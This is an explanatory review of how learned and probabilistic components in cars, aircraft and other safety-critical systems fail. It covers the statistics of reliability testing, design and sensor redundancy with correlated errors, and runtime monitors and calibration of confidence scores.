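# Mitigation strategies for learned and probabilistic components in safety-critical systems: what the evidence shows

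## How learned components fail and what counts as evidence

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, such as a car, aircraft, train, medical implant or industrial robot. Many of these systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on example data instead of rules written by engineers. A learned component is usually a neural network, which is a large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples closely enough. A probabilistic component is any part whose output is an estimate with some chance of error. An object detector is probabilistic and nowadays almost always learned. A statistical tracker that combines radar readings into a position estimate is probabilistic but not learned, because engineers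 wrote every line of it.

Ten times a second, a network in a car might turn the image from a camera behind the windscreen into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a score. A tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into moving objects, a planner picks a path and a speed, and a controller works the brakes and steering. This network does perception, the most familiar job for a learned component. Other learned components compute control commands for a motor or an implant, or do diagnosis. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other firms, lists networks that check welds on a car body or flag abnormal patterns in maintenance data. It also lists networks that act as "virtual sensors", which estimate a physical quantity from other readings and can stand in for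 a real sensor.

Errors pass from one component to the next. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, distinguishes a fault (a deviation in a signal), an error (the resulting wrong estimate of the system's state) and a failure (when the error breaks a safety or mission requirement). If a car's detector misses a person in the lane, the missing detection box is the fault, the tracker's record of an empty lane is the error, and driving into the person is the failure. A safeguard has to act between the missing box and the collision.

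### Why the usual assurance does not transfer

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic errors. A chip burning out is a random failure. Nobody can predict when a given chip will fail, but failures across many identical chips follow a probability distribution, so engineers can measure a failure rate and fit a spare. A systematic error is a mistake in the design, so every copy has it, and only a change to the design or process removes it.

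Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. They still look random from outside because a program answers each input either rightly or wrongly and the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, as Butler and Finelli of NASA explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A trained network with frozen weights fits this description well. Delseny and colleagues argue that learned models also carry random error, because they are trained on a noisy and finite sample of data. They conclude that present software standards, which address only systematic faults, do not apply. On either view, running a second copy of the same network in a car protects against a broken chip but does not help when the network misses a pedestrian.

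Established industries rely on a documented process to guard against systematic errors. Engineers refine requirements level by level down to code, reviewers check the code against the requirements, and testers run tests until they have covered every instruction and branch. None of these steps works as intended for a trained network.

Written requirements for a learned component soon become incomplete, because even basic terms are hard to define. Delseny and colleagues try to specify "pedestrian". The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out someone in a wheelchair. "Person" captures the intent but leads on to "human", and further definitions never produce anything that one can check against pixels. In practice the training data fill the gap, so they become part of the specification, including any omissions. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, accepts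 that a regulator cannot separate the behaviour of a machine learning model from the data and training that produced it.

Code review works no better, because a network's code is a short list of arithmetic operations and its behaviour depends on the weights. Coverage testing also fails, because almost any image, whether of a child or a blank wall, runs the same instructions, so a single image can yield 100% coverage. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that a set of tests activates strongly. However, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily expose more faults. A critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), examined the only criterion that meets all eight design requirements set for such measures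 and still found it unsound.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes two further obstacles. Testers lack an oracle (an independent source of the right answer for every test input) and a reliable criterion for when to stop testing.

Small networks are an exception. When the inputs are a few numbers, each rounded to a fixed grid, engineers can run every allowed input and compare the output with a formally defined correct answer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents this exhaustive testing, with every discrepancy corrected, as a route to certification. Engineers cannot test every camera image this way, because the number of possible one-megapixel colour images, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than seven million digits.

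The first international standard for certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment, ED-324, is still under development, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the body that writes European aviation standards.

### The failures that safeguards must contain

The best-known failures of learned components involve unfamiliar inputs. Training fits a network to a sample of the world, which doesn't guarantee good performance on inputs unlike that sample, such as an overturned lorry, a person in a carnival costume, or snow on a lens. Engineers call these out-of-distribution inputs. ISO 21448, a car industry standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers the wider problem of danger that arises although no part has broken. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Developers are expected to shrink the unknown and unsafe group as far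 as acceptable effort allows, but not to eliminate it.

Ordinary inputs also cause errors, though rarely. A network that is right on 99.99% of frames errs about every 17 minutes at ten frames a second. Most of these errors do no harm because the next frame corrects them, but the error rate is still far above the usual safety targets. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight-control program running ten times a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. That probability is far too low to measure with any test set of labelled images.

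Misplaced confidence makes both kinds of error worse. The confidence score for each bounding box comes from the same weights as the label, so a wrong label can have a high score. If the tracker weighs camera against radar by their scores, a high-scoring but wrong camera detection can override a correct radar echo. EASA warns that operators can also misplace their confidence, by trusting a system's output too much or too little.

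Learned components can also fail when their inputs change in ways that should not matter. Engineers call a component locally robust if similar inputs get equivalent outputs, and trained networks often lack this property. Some of these changes are accidents of light or dirt, and others are deliberate attacks. Bulusu describes attacks on lidar, a laser range sensor, that create ghost obstacles or delete real ones without altering the car's software. An attacker searches for the inputs on which a system fails, so a failure rate measured on normal traffic is weak evidence of what an attacker can achieve.

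Errors can also persist from frame to frame, so multiplying per-frame miss rates can greatly understate the risk. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the brakes need only one detection in five frames. If the misses were independent, the network would miss her in all five frames once in ten billion times. But successive frames are nearly identical, and whatever hid the pedestrian in one will probably hide her in the next. In the worst case, the chance of five misses stays at 1%. Components with memory add to the problem, because a wrong internal state can corrupt later outputs even after the inputs recover. Bulusu's example is an attack on drones in which a sound tone excites a resonance in the gyroscope. The gyroscope gives a biased rotation reading, the bias enters the estimator's state, and the controller destabilises the drone by correcting for movement that didn't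 happen.

### What testing alone can settle

If nobody can inspect the design, perhaps one can simply run the system for long enough. How long is a matter of elementary probability. Let each trial (a mile, an hour, a flight) fail with an unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

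(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim. Showing that the rate is below p at the same confidence level takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

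Rules for large passenger aircraft require that a highly critical function such as flight control be lost no more than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by the rule of three takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for ten thousand machines running continuously. Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculated only the expected time to the first failure. With ten thousand copies on test, it was 114 years.

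The standard is lower for road vehicles, because they are compared with human drivers. In the United States, 1.26 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, its makers need 3 ÷ (1.26 × 10⁻⁸), or about 240 million miles, without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 375 million miles. The required mileage also rises as the human death rate falls. That rate fell to an estimated 1.10 for 2025 and, according to NHTSA's latest release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, to 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require about 294 million miles without a death.

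In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the rate for human drivers at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This would only put an upper limit on the rate. Measuring it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to set the same kind of limit on the injury rate.

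Makers who want to show that their cars are much safer than human drivers need even more test driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by engineers at the driver-assistance firm Mobileye, takes a target of one death per billion hours of driving and estimates that verifying it would require 30 billion miles, or a billion hours at 30 miles an hour. Even this estimate is low, because a car that fails at exactly the target rate has a 37% chance of driving that far without a death, and its record would then look the same as that of a perfect car.

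The arithmetic also assumes a fixed system, but each retraining produces a new one, and its count of failure-free miles restarts at zero unless someone can argue that the old miles still apply. Butler and Finelli examined whether reliability could instead be predicted by extrapolating a program's improvement as its faults are repaired. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. They extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and that just waiting for the last of those faults to appear would take 340,000 years.

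Trials must also resemble service, so a test record is evidence only for stated conditions. The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines the term "operational design domain", which is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and times of day, in which the makers intend a system to work. When a United Nations regulation first allowed automated lane-keeping systems in 2020, it limited this domain to speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

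Other evidence can reduce the test driving required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from a stated prior confidence and makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything the prior leaves open. Suppose engineers have grounds to be 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, for instance because simple, conventional safety channels back up its learned core. To reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, they then need 69 million death-free miles, where Kalra and Paddock's method needs 275 million. Going from 90% to 95% confidence means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the test drive only has to multiply them by 2.1. If p is the human death rate per mile, a car no better than a human driver has a chance of about e⁻ᵖⁿ of driving n miles without a death, and that chance falls to 1/2.1 when n is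 roughly ln 2.1 divided by p. The saving depends on the 90% prior, which is unjustified if the backup tends to fail on the same occasions as the learned core.

This is the practical reason for safeguards. Delseny and colleagues argue that when a model's own uncertainty is well above the acceptable risk, developing the model more rigorously does not solve the problem, and designers have to add a mitigation that does not depend on the model.

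### Kinds of evidence

Evidence that a mitigation works comes in several grades, and the same one may have good evidence at one grade and none at the next.

A mathematical proof covers every case within its model, including cases that no tester would have thought of, but nothing outside it. If the equations assume dry tarmac, the car can still slide on ice even though the proof is valid. The property being proved also needs an exact mathematical form, which "brake for pedestrians" does not have.

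Simulation with injected faults is a relatively cheap way to test a safeguard. Engineers deliberately cause an error, for example by blanking the camera or deleting a box from the network's output, and check whether the safeguard contains it. They can repeat a deadly situation thousands of times, and they avoid the oracle problem of not knowing the correct output, because they placed every pedestrian in the scene. The results depend on how closely the simulation matches the real world and on which faults the engineers thought to inject. Automated search can help choose the tests. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) used it on networks that compute electrical stimulation for the retina and visual cortex, and found outputs that broke safety limits but that the usual validation metrics had missed. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds some, because it may have missed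 them.

Hardware and flight tests include real sensors, delays and physics. They also catch changes made when a network is installed on the vehicle. Delseny and colleagues warn that engineers often reduce a network's numerical precision to fit it on a small onboard computer, which can alter its behaviour. The weakness of these tests is that few are run. By the rule of three, thirty flights without a failure are still compatible with a failure on one flight in ten.

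In a controlled trial, researchers compare people or sites with and without the safeguard, preferably assigned at random, so that they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the safeguard. Controlled trials provide the best evidence of cause and effect, and they suit questions about doctors, drivers and other human supervisors. They are seldom large enough to measure an effect on deaths, so they tend to measure a proxy such as reaction time or the share of errors caught. Researchers then need a separate argument that improving the proxy saves lives.

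A field record, such as the crash rate of a driverless fleet, measures performance in a sample of real operating conditions. Drawing conclusions from it requires many miles, as the figures above show. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million autonomous miles by 2015 with 11 crashes, and Kalra and Paddock report that a comparison with human drivers could suggest fewer minor crashes but could not support any conclusion about injuries or deaths. The comparison must also be fair, since a fleet that keeps to dry, slow streets should have a lower crash rate than the national average regardless of its software. Because the record reflects the performance of the whole vehicle, it is also hard to tell which safeguard produced the result.

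Accident investigation starts from a failure and reconstructs the chain of events behind it in detail. Bulusu cites crash analyses of drones that became unstable because the firmware kept its old control settings after the payload changed, a kind of mismatch that often passes laboratory tests. One such finding is enough to establish that a failure mode is real and that the existing safeguards did not stop it. It can't establish how often the failure occurs, because investigators don't examine flights that land safely.

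## Redundancy: whether separately built models fail separately

Redundancy means giving one job to several components, so that the system keeps working when one fails. The simplest form is replication, which uses identical copies. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that replication protects against worn-out parts because they fail independently. Replication does not protect against mistakes in the design. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, cite the North American power blackout of 2003, in which the backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

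Design diversity replaces identical copies with different designs for the same job. In software this is called N-version programming. N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, the programs run side by side, and a voter passes on the majority's answer. The equivalent for neural networks is to train several on different data or with different architectures (the arrangement of layers that the data pass through). Sensor diversity goes further and gives each channel a different physical measurement. For example, a camera records light, a radar times radio echoes, and a lidar times reflected laser pulses.

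### The arithmetic of voting

Take three versions that are each wrong on a fraction p of inputs, and a voter that follows any two that agree. Suppose also that failures are independent, so that one version's error on an input says nothing about whether another version errs there. The vote goes wrong if exactly two versions fail, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, with probability p³. Together:

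P(vote fails) = 3p² − 2p³

If three versions fail independently, each with probability p = 0.01, a majority vote fails with probability about 0.0003, so the system is about 34 times less likely to fail than a single version. The gain grows as the versions improve. With p = 0.0001, the vote fails about three times in a hundred million.

A different voting rule suits systems where the main danger is a missed detection. For example, a car could brake whenever any one of three channels reports a pedestrian. If the channels fail independently and each misses a pedestrian with probability p, all three miss with probability p³, or one in a million for p = 0.01. However, the car also brakes for every false alarm from any channel.

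Multiplying small probabilities in this way would solve much of the testing problem. Nobody can drive long enough to show that a single system fails only once in a billion hours, but many developers could show that each of two channels fails only once in 30,000 hours. If the channels failed independently, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours (30,000 squared). There is a general reason to doubt that they fail independently.

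### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how software versions fail when teams write them in complete isolation. Their central quantity is the intensity θ(x), the probability that a version drawn at random from all those that teams might write would fail on input x. The intensity is near zero for an empty road and much higher for a pedestrian in dark clothes against low sun.

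Two isolated teams produce versions that both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system meets in service gives

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. If versions failed independently, only the term (E[θ])² would remain. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even though no team influenced another.

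Voting can lose its whole benefit when versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose that all failures fall on 2% of inputs, and that each version independently fails on half of those. A single version then fails on 1% of all inputs. On a hard input, a two-out-of-three vote fails with probability 3(0.5)² − 2(0.5)³ = 0.5, so the vote also fails on 1% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, voting would reduce the failure rate by a factor of 34.

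Whether voting helps depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. With a single-version failure rate of 1%, if failures are spread over 10% of inputs with an intensity of 0.1 (the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input), a majority vote of three versions fails on 0.28% of inputs, which is a useful gain. If the failures are concentrated on 1.25% of inputs with an intensity of 0.8, the vote fails on 1.12%, which is worse than using one version. Voting makes failure less likely on inputs with an intensity below one half and more likely on those above it. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition that the inputs must meet for several versions to fail less often than one.

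*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the model to versions built by different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for method A are also hard for method B. The covariance can be small or even negative, and when it is negative, joint failures are rarer than under independence. A camera and a radar are in principle two such methods, because glare impairs a camera but not a radar.

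### Experiments with programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The experimenters then ran the versions on one million random inputs and compared each output with a reference program's. The versions were individually very reliable, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the finding, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing their work.

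Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and asked each to write one program from the original specification. Twelve configurations delivered no program, five programs crashed and four gave wrong answers in the acceptance tests, which left 48. Two or more of the 48 failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

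The experimenters then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with each group's output decided by vote. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The median was zero for both, because 27 of the 48 programs and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

Most of this apparent threefold gain comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 put together. The published counts imply that 18 programs, including the bad one, failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group that contains at least two of the 18 fails on all 419, and such groups make up 31% of the total. A single program picked at random has an 18 in 48, or 37.5%, chance of failing on those inputs. Voting therefore lowered the risk on them only from 37.5% to 31%, close to what the Eckhardt and Lee model predicts for an intensity of 0.375.

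Most of the shared failures came from one geometric error. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The error appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems. A subtler group of failures came from an ambiguity in how the specification defines an angle.

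Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on a much broader set of tasks. They tested twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems and counted a program as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three versions and to 0.91 with five, less than half the gain that independence would have given. Groups of three that mixed different models achieved 44% of the possible gain, and groups from a single model 27%. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference. The strongest model alone had a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the strongest pairing. When the researchers read about 650 faulty programs by hand, they often found that failures that looked different from outside had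 the same underlying mistake.

These experiments all tested ordinary programs. Even the programs written by an AI run as fixed instructions and contain no neural network, so the results do not carry over directly to a network that detects pedestrians. They do show that isolating developers from one another is not enough to make their programs fail independently.

### Experiments with image networks

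Perception networks learn from labelled examples, so their designers can vary the examples as well as the network design. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested how much such variation makes two networks' errors more independent. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or to sort small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the correlation of their errors. The correlation is 0 if the networks err independently and 1 if they always err on the same images.

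Errors in pairs with the same training data, architecture and method of setting the starting weights had a correlation of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on photographs. Pairs that differed in all three respects still had correlations of 0.58 and 0.65. Nearly all of the reduction came from separate training data rather than from changes to the architecture or starting weights. At a correlation of 0.58, if one network misreads a letter, the other also misreads it about 62% of the time, although its overall error rate is 10%.

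The researchers also tried to train the networks to make different mistakes by penalizing a network whenever it gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks became more different mainly by making more mistakes, and average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

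When the researchers sorted the images by the two networks' certainty, the correlation was close to 1 for the most certain answers, even for pairs that differed in data, architecture and starting weights. It fell to about 0.25 for the least certain. A second network of the same kind therefore adds the least when both networks are most certain.

The consequences for testing follow from a short formula. If two channels each fail with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation of their failures, then

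P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If the two channels fail independently, both fail with probability p². When the correlation ρ is larger than p, the term ρp dominates, and the second channel reduces the failure rate only by a factor of about 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, far lower than any correlation in these experiments, that factor is about 100, however reliable the channels are.

Suppose a car has two perception channels and a death follows only if both fail. The table gives the distance, calculated from the formula, that each channel would have to cover without a potentially fatal error, with enough confidence in each to give 95% confidence in the pair. For comparison, a direct test against the human rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles takes about 240 million miles.

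| Correlation of failures | Highest acceptable failure rate per channel, per mile | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 33,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 million |
| 0.25 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 73 million |
| 0.6 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 176 million |

At a correlation of 0.6, typical of the pairs in the experiment, most of the original test drive is still needed. The table also assumes that the testers already know the correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that, even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is small enough to justify the short test takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Their own estimates, in labelled images for German roads, also rise steeply with correlation. In the most favourable case, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion images, while two networks need 52 million if they are independent and 37 billion if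 their correlation is 0.01.

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) studied a task closer to driving than sorting letters and thumbnails. They ran five object detectors with different architectures on 2,000 images from a car in the CARLA driving simulator and looked for errors that all the detectors shared. Errors made up 19% of the objects that a single detector found or should have found, while errors common to all five made up only 4%. A system that always chose the right detector could have avoided the other errors.

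A real voter does not have that information. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed objects and false detections. The best single detector scored 0.588. They added two detectors to the original five and tried all 35 groups of three, but the best majority vote scored only 0.571. A rule that accepted any object reported by any of the three did slightly better than the best single detector, at 0.593. A group of four that required two votes scored 0.609. Adding the weakest of the original five detectors to that group raised the required majority to three votes and cut the score to 0.559.

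The choice of detectors to combine also mattered. Three detectors from the YOLO family shared 13% of errors, while the most varied group of three shared 5%. Adding cameras with the same detector was less effective than using different detectors. Four cameras mounted 30 or 60 centimetres to the side reduced the shared errors from 19% to 10%, but the majority vote's score fell from 0.522 to 0.374. An object appears at a different place in each camera's image, so boxes around the same object may not overlap enough to count as agreement. Part of the fall also comes from the scoring, which used the centre camera's view as the ground truth.

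### Models from competing companies

Language models tend to make the same errors, even though many are built by rival firms with separate staff and budgets. This can be checked on a large scale because many firms' models have answered the same public questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second collection of 349 models, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

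Language models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even across companies and architectures. Evidence from language models alone can't establish that perception networks behave the same way, but if they do, a second network would become less valuable as both improve.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, giving 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, but independent errors would have reached a correct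 majority on about 98% of questions.

The same figures also support voting, since the vote's 84.3% is well above the average model's score and only four of the fifteen models did better.

### Different sensors

In theory, using different sensors should make failures more independent than using different networks, because different inputs should be hard for sensors that rely on different physics. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving five networks views of the same three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit, each from a different angle. The average correlation of the networks' errors fell to about 0.25. All five were still wrong together on about 3% of digits, roughly thirty times as often as their individual error rates would imply if their errors were independent. The researchers caution that viewing angles are a toy substitute for a camera, a lidar and a radar,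 and that the result does not directly apply to them.

Tests on real hardware have exposed gaps that the design was supposed to close. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a golf cart with a stereo camera and a lidar. The lidar was part of a safety monitor meant, among other tasks, to catch obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In a laboratory test, the lidar either missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly, and the team had to move the obstacle before the lidar would trigger the brake. The problem had not appeared in simulation. Although the two sensors work on different physical principles, neither covered that region well on this cart.

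With only two sensors, there is also no majority when they disagree, for example when the camera reports a clear road and the lidar reports an obstacle. The golf cart gave priority to the lidar's distance and checked it against the stereo camera's, but only when the camera's object detector had found a vehicle. Whether the cart used the lidar's distance therefore depended on a neural network, and if the network missed a vehicle, the cart could ignore a lidar that was working correctly.

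How much protection multiple sensors give depends largely on where the car combines their data. In some designs, one network takes in the camera, lidar and radar data together, so for testing purposes it is a single learned component. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that only a direct test can establish its reliability. If each sensor has its own network and the results are combined afterwards, one network's output can contradict another's, but the combining step can discard the disagreement if one network is wrongly confident.

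Different sensors can also fail together because they observe the same scene. Heavy rain scatters both the light that reaches a camera and the pulses from a lidar, and a matt black object at night gives a camera little contrast and a lidar a weak echo. Deliberate attacks can affect one sensor or both. The lidar attacks that Bulusu describes don't change the camera image, so the camera's output can still conflict with the lidar's. An attacker who places a solid object on the road chooses its shape and surface, and can try to fool both sensors with it. A radar adds a third kind of measurement, which makes this harder but not impossible.

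Even diversity that engineers have measured may disappear after an update. When Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a model that classifies network traffic as clean or hostile, its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of the roughly 170,000 test items that the old version had classified correctly. They raise the possibility, which they have not studied, that a similar change in the model that processes a car's camera images could stop the camera from compensating for a weakness of the lidar, and that an average score would not reveal this.

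### What redundancy buys without independence

Defenders of redundancy reply that a second version is worth having if it catches some of the first one's errors, even if the two don't fail independently. The experiments show that it usually does catch some. Bloomfield and colleagues used data from Knight and Leveson and from a programming competition with thousands of entrants, and concluded that a diverse design lowers the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude on average. Ron and colleagues see their own result as confirming this view.

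In the votes among coding agents, contest programs and legal question-answerers, the group did better than a member picked at random, but mostly no better than the best member. Developers could use the best member alone if they knew which one it was, but often they do not. The worst program written by the coding agents failed on about 1% of inputs, and a program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 acceptance tests without an error. Voting protects developers against unknowingly relying on such a program.

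The size of the benefit also depends on how the system handles disagreement. A majority vote among three versions has to produce an answer every time, and it fails whenever two versions err in the same way. A pair that stops the machine when its answers differ fails dangerously only if both versions are wrong and agree. That standard is much easier to meet, and the large improvements in the programming competition are for pairs. Comparing pairs works for a machine that can stop safely. It works less well for yes-or-no outputs such as "pedestrian present", because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

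Redundancy cannot deliver the very low failure probability that made it attractive. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom. Bloomfield and colleagues, who favour diversity, also advise developers not to assume independence and to use measured correlations where possible. The correlations of 0.58 to 0.65 measured for two networks that look at the same images justify dividing the failure rate by less than two. The correlation of 0.25 in the digit experiment would justify dividing it by about four. Anyone who wants a larger factor needs a second channel that differs more from the first than another network does, such as a simple conventional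 backup or a human reader, and has to measure how often the two fail together.

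## Confidence scores and input monitors: detecting when a model is likely to be wrong

A runtime monitor is software that watches a component in operation and raises an alarm when its inputs, internal state or outputs look wrong. Unlike a second channel, it does not repeat the network's task. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and noted that the right answers are often unavailable in operation, so engineers watch for indirect signs of error, such as a change in the inputs.

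### Unusual, unsure and wrong

Discussions of monitoring often conflate three questions: whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the network's output is uncertain, and whether that output is wrong. These questions can have different answers, for example in a network trained only to label photographs as "cat" or "dog".

| Photograph and output | Input unusual? | Network unsure? | Output wrong? |
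|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, labelled "dog" with a score of 0.98 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Badly overexposed cat, labelled "cat" with 0.97 | Yes | No | No |
| Cat half hidden by a chair, labelled "cat" with 0.55 | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary dog with pointed ears, labelled "cat" with 0.96 | No | No | Yes |

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network can learn to separate cats from dogs without learning what separates animals from aircraft, so its internal features for an aeroplane can closely resemble those for a dog. In one test, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect photographs of dogs by measuring how far their features lay from those of the training images. The method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network's features for dogs and cats overlapped.

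Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object to using an input's unusualness as a stand-in for error. They point out that nobody can say exactly where "unusual" begins. When they brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, with no obvious point at which the images stopped being ordinary. Whether an output is wrong is much clearer, and easy to check on labelled test data.

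They also tested what a perfect detector of unusual inputs would achieve. They combined 27 sets of unusual images with two network designs and simulated the detector by using the true labels "ordinary" and "unusual". When the unusual images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors fell on ordinary images. It did worse on images altered by blur, brightness or deliberate attack, where it also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly. Unusual images are rarer in normal service than in these tests, so ordinary images would account for more of the errors and the detector would miss a larger share.

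### Calibration, ensembles and abstention

The simplest monitor is a threshold on the network's own confidence score. The score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Engineers check this on labelled data by grouping outputs with similar scores and measuring the fraction correct in each group. If the scores are too high or too low, they fit a curve that converts each raw score into the observed frequency of correct outputs. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), which describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards, does this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases as the raw score rises.

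A calibrated score can still be useless for detecting errors. A network that is right on 90% of frames and gives every frame a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong outputs get the same score as its correct ones.

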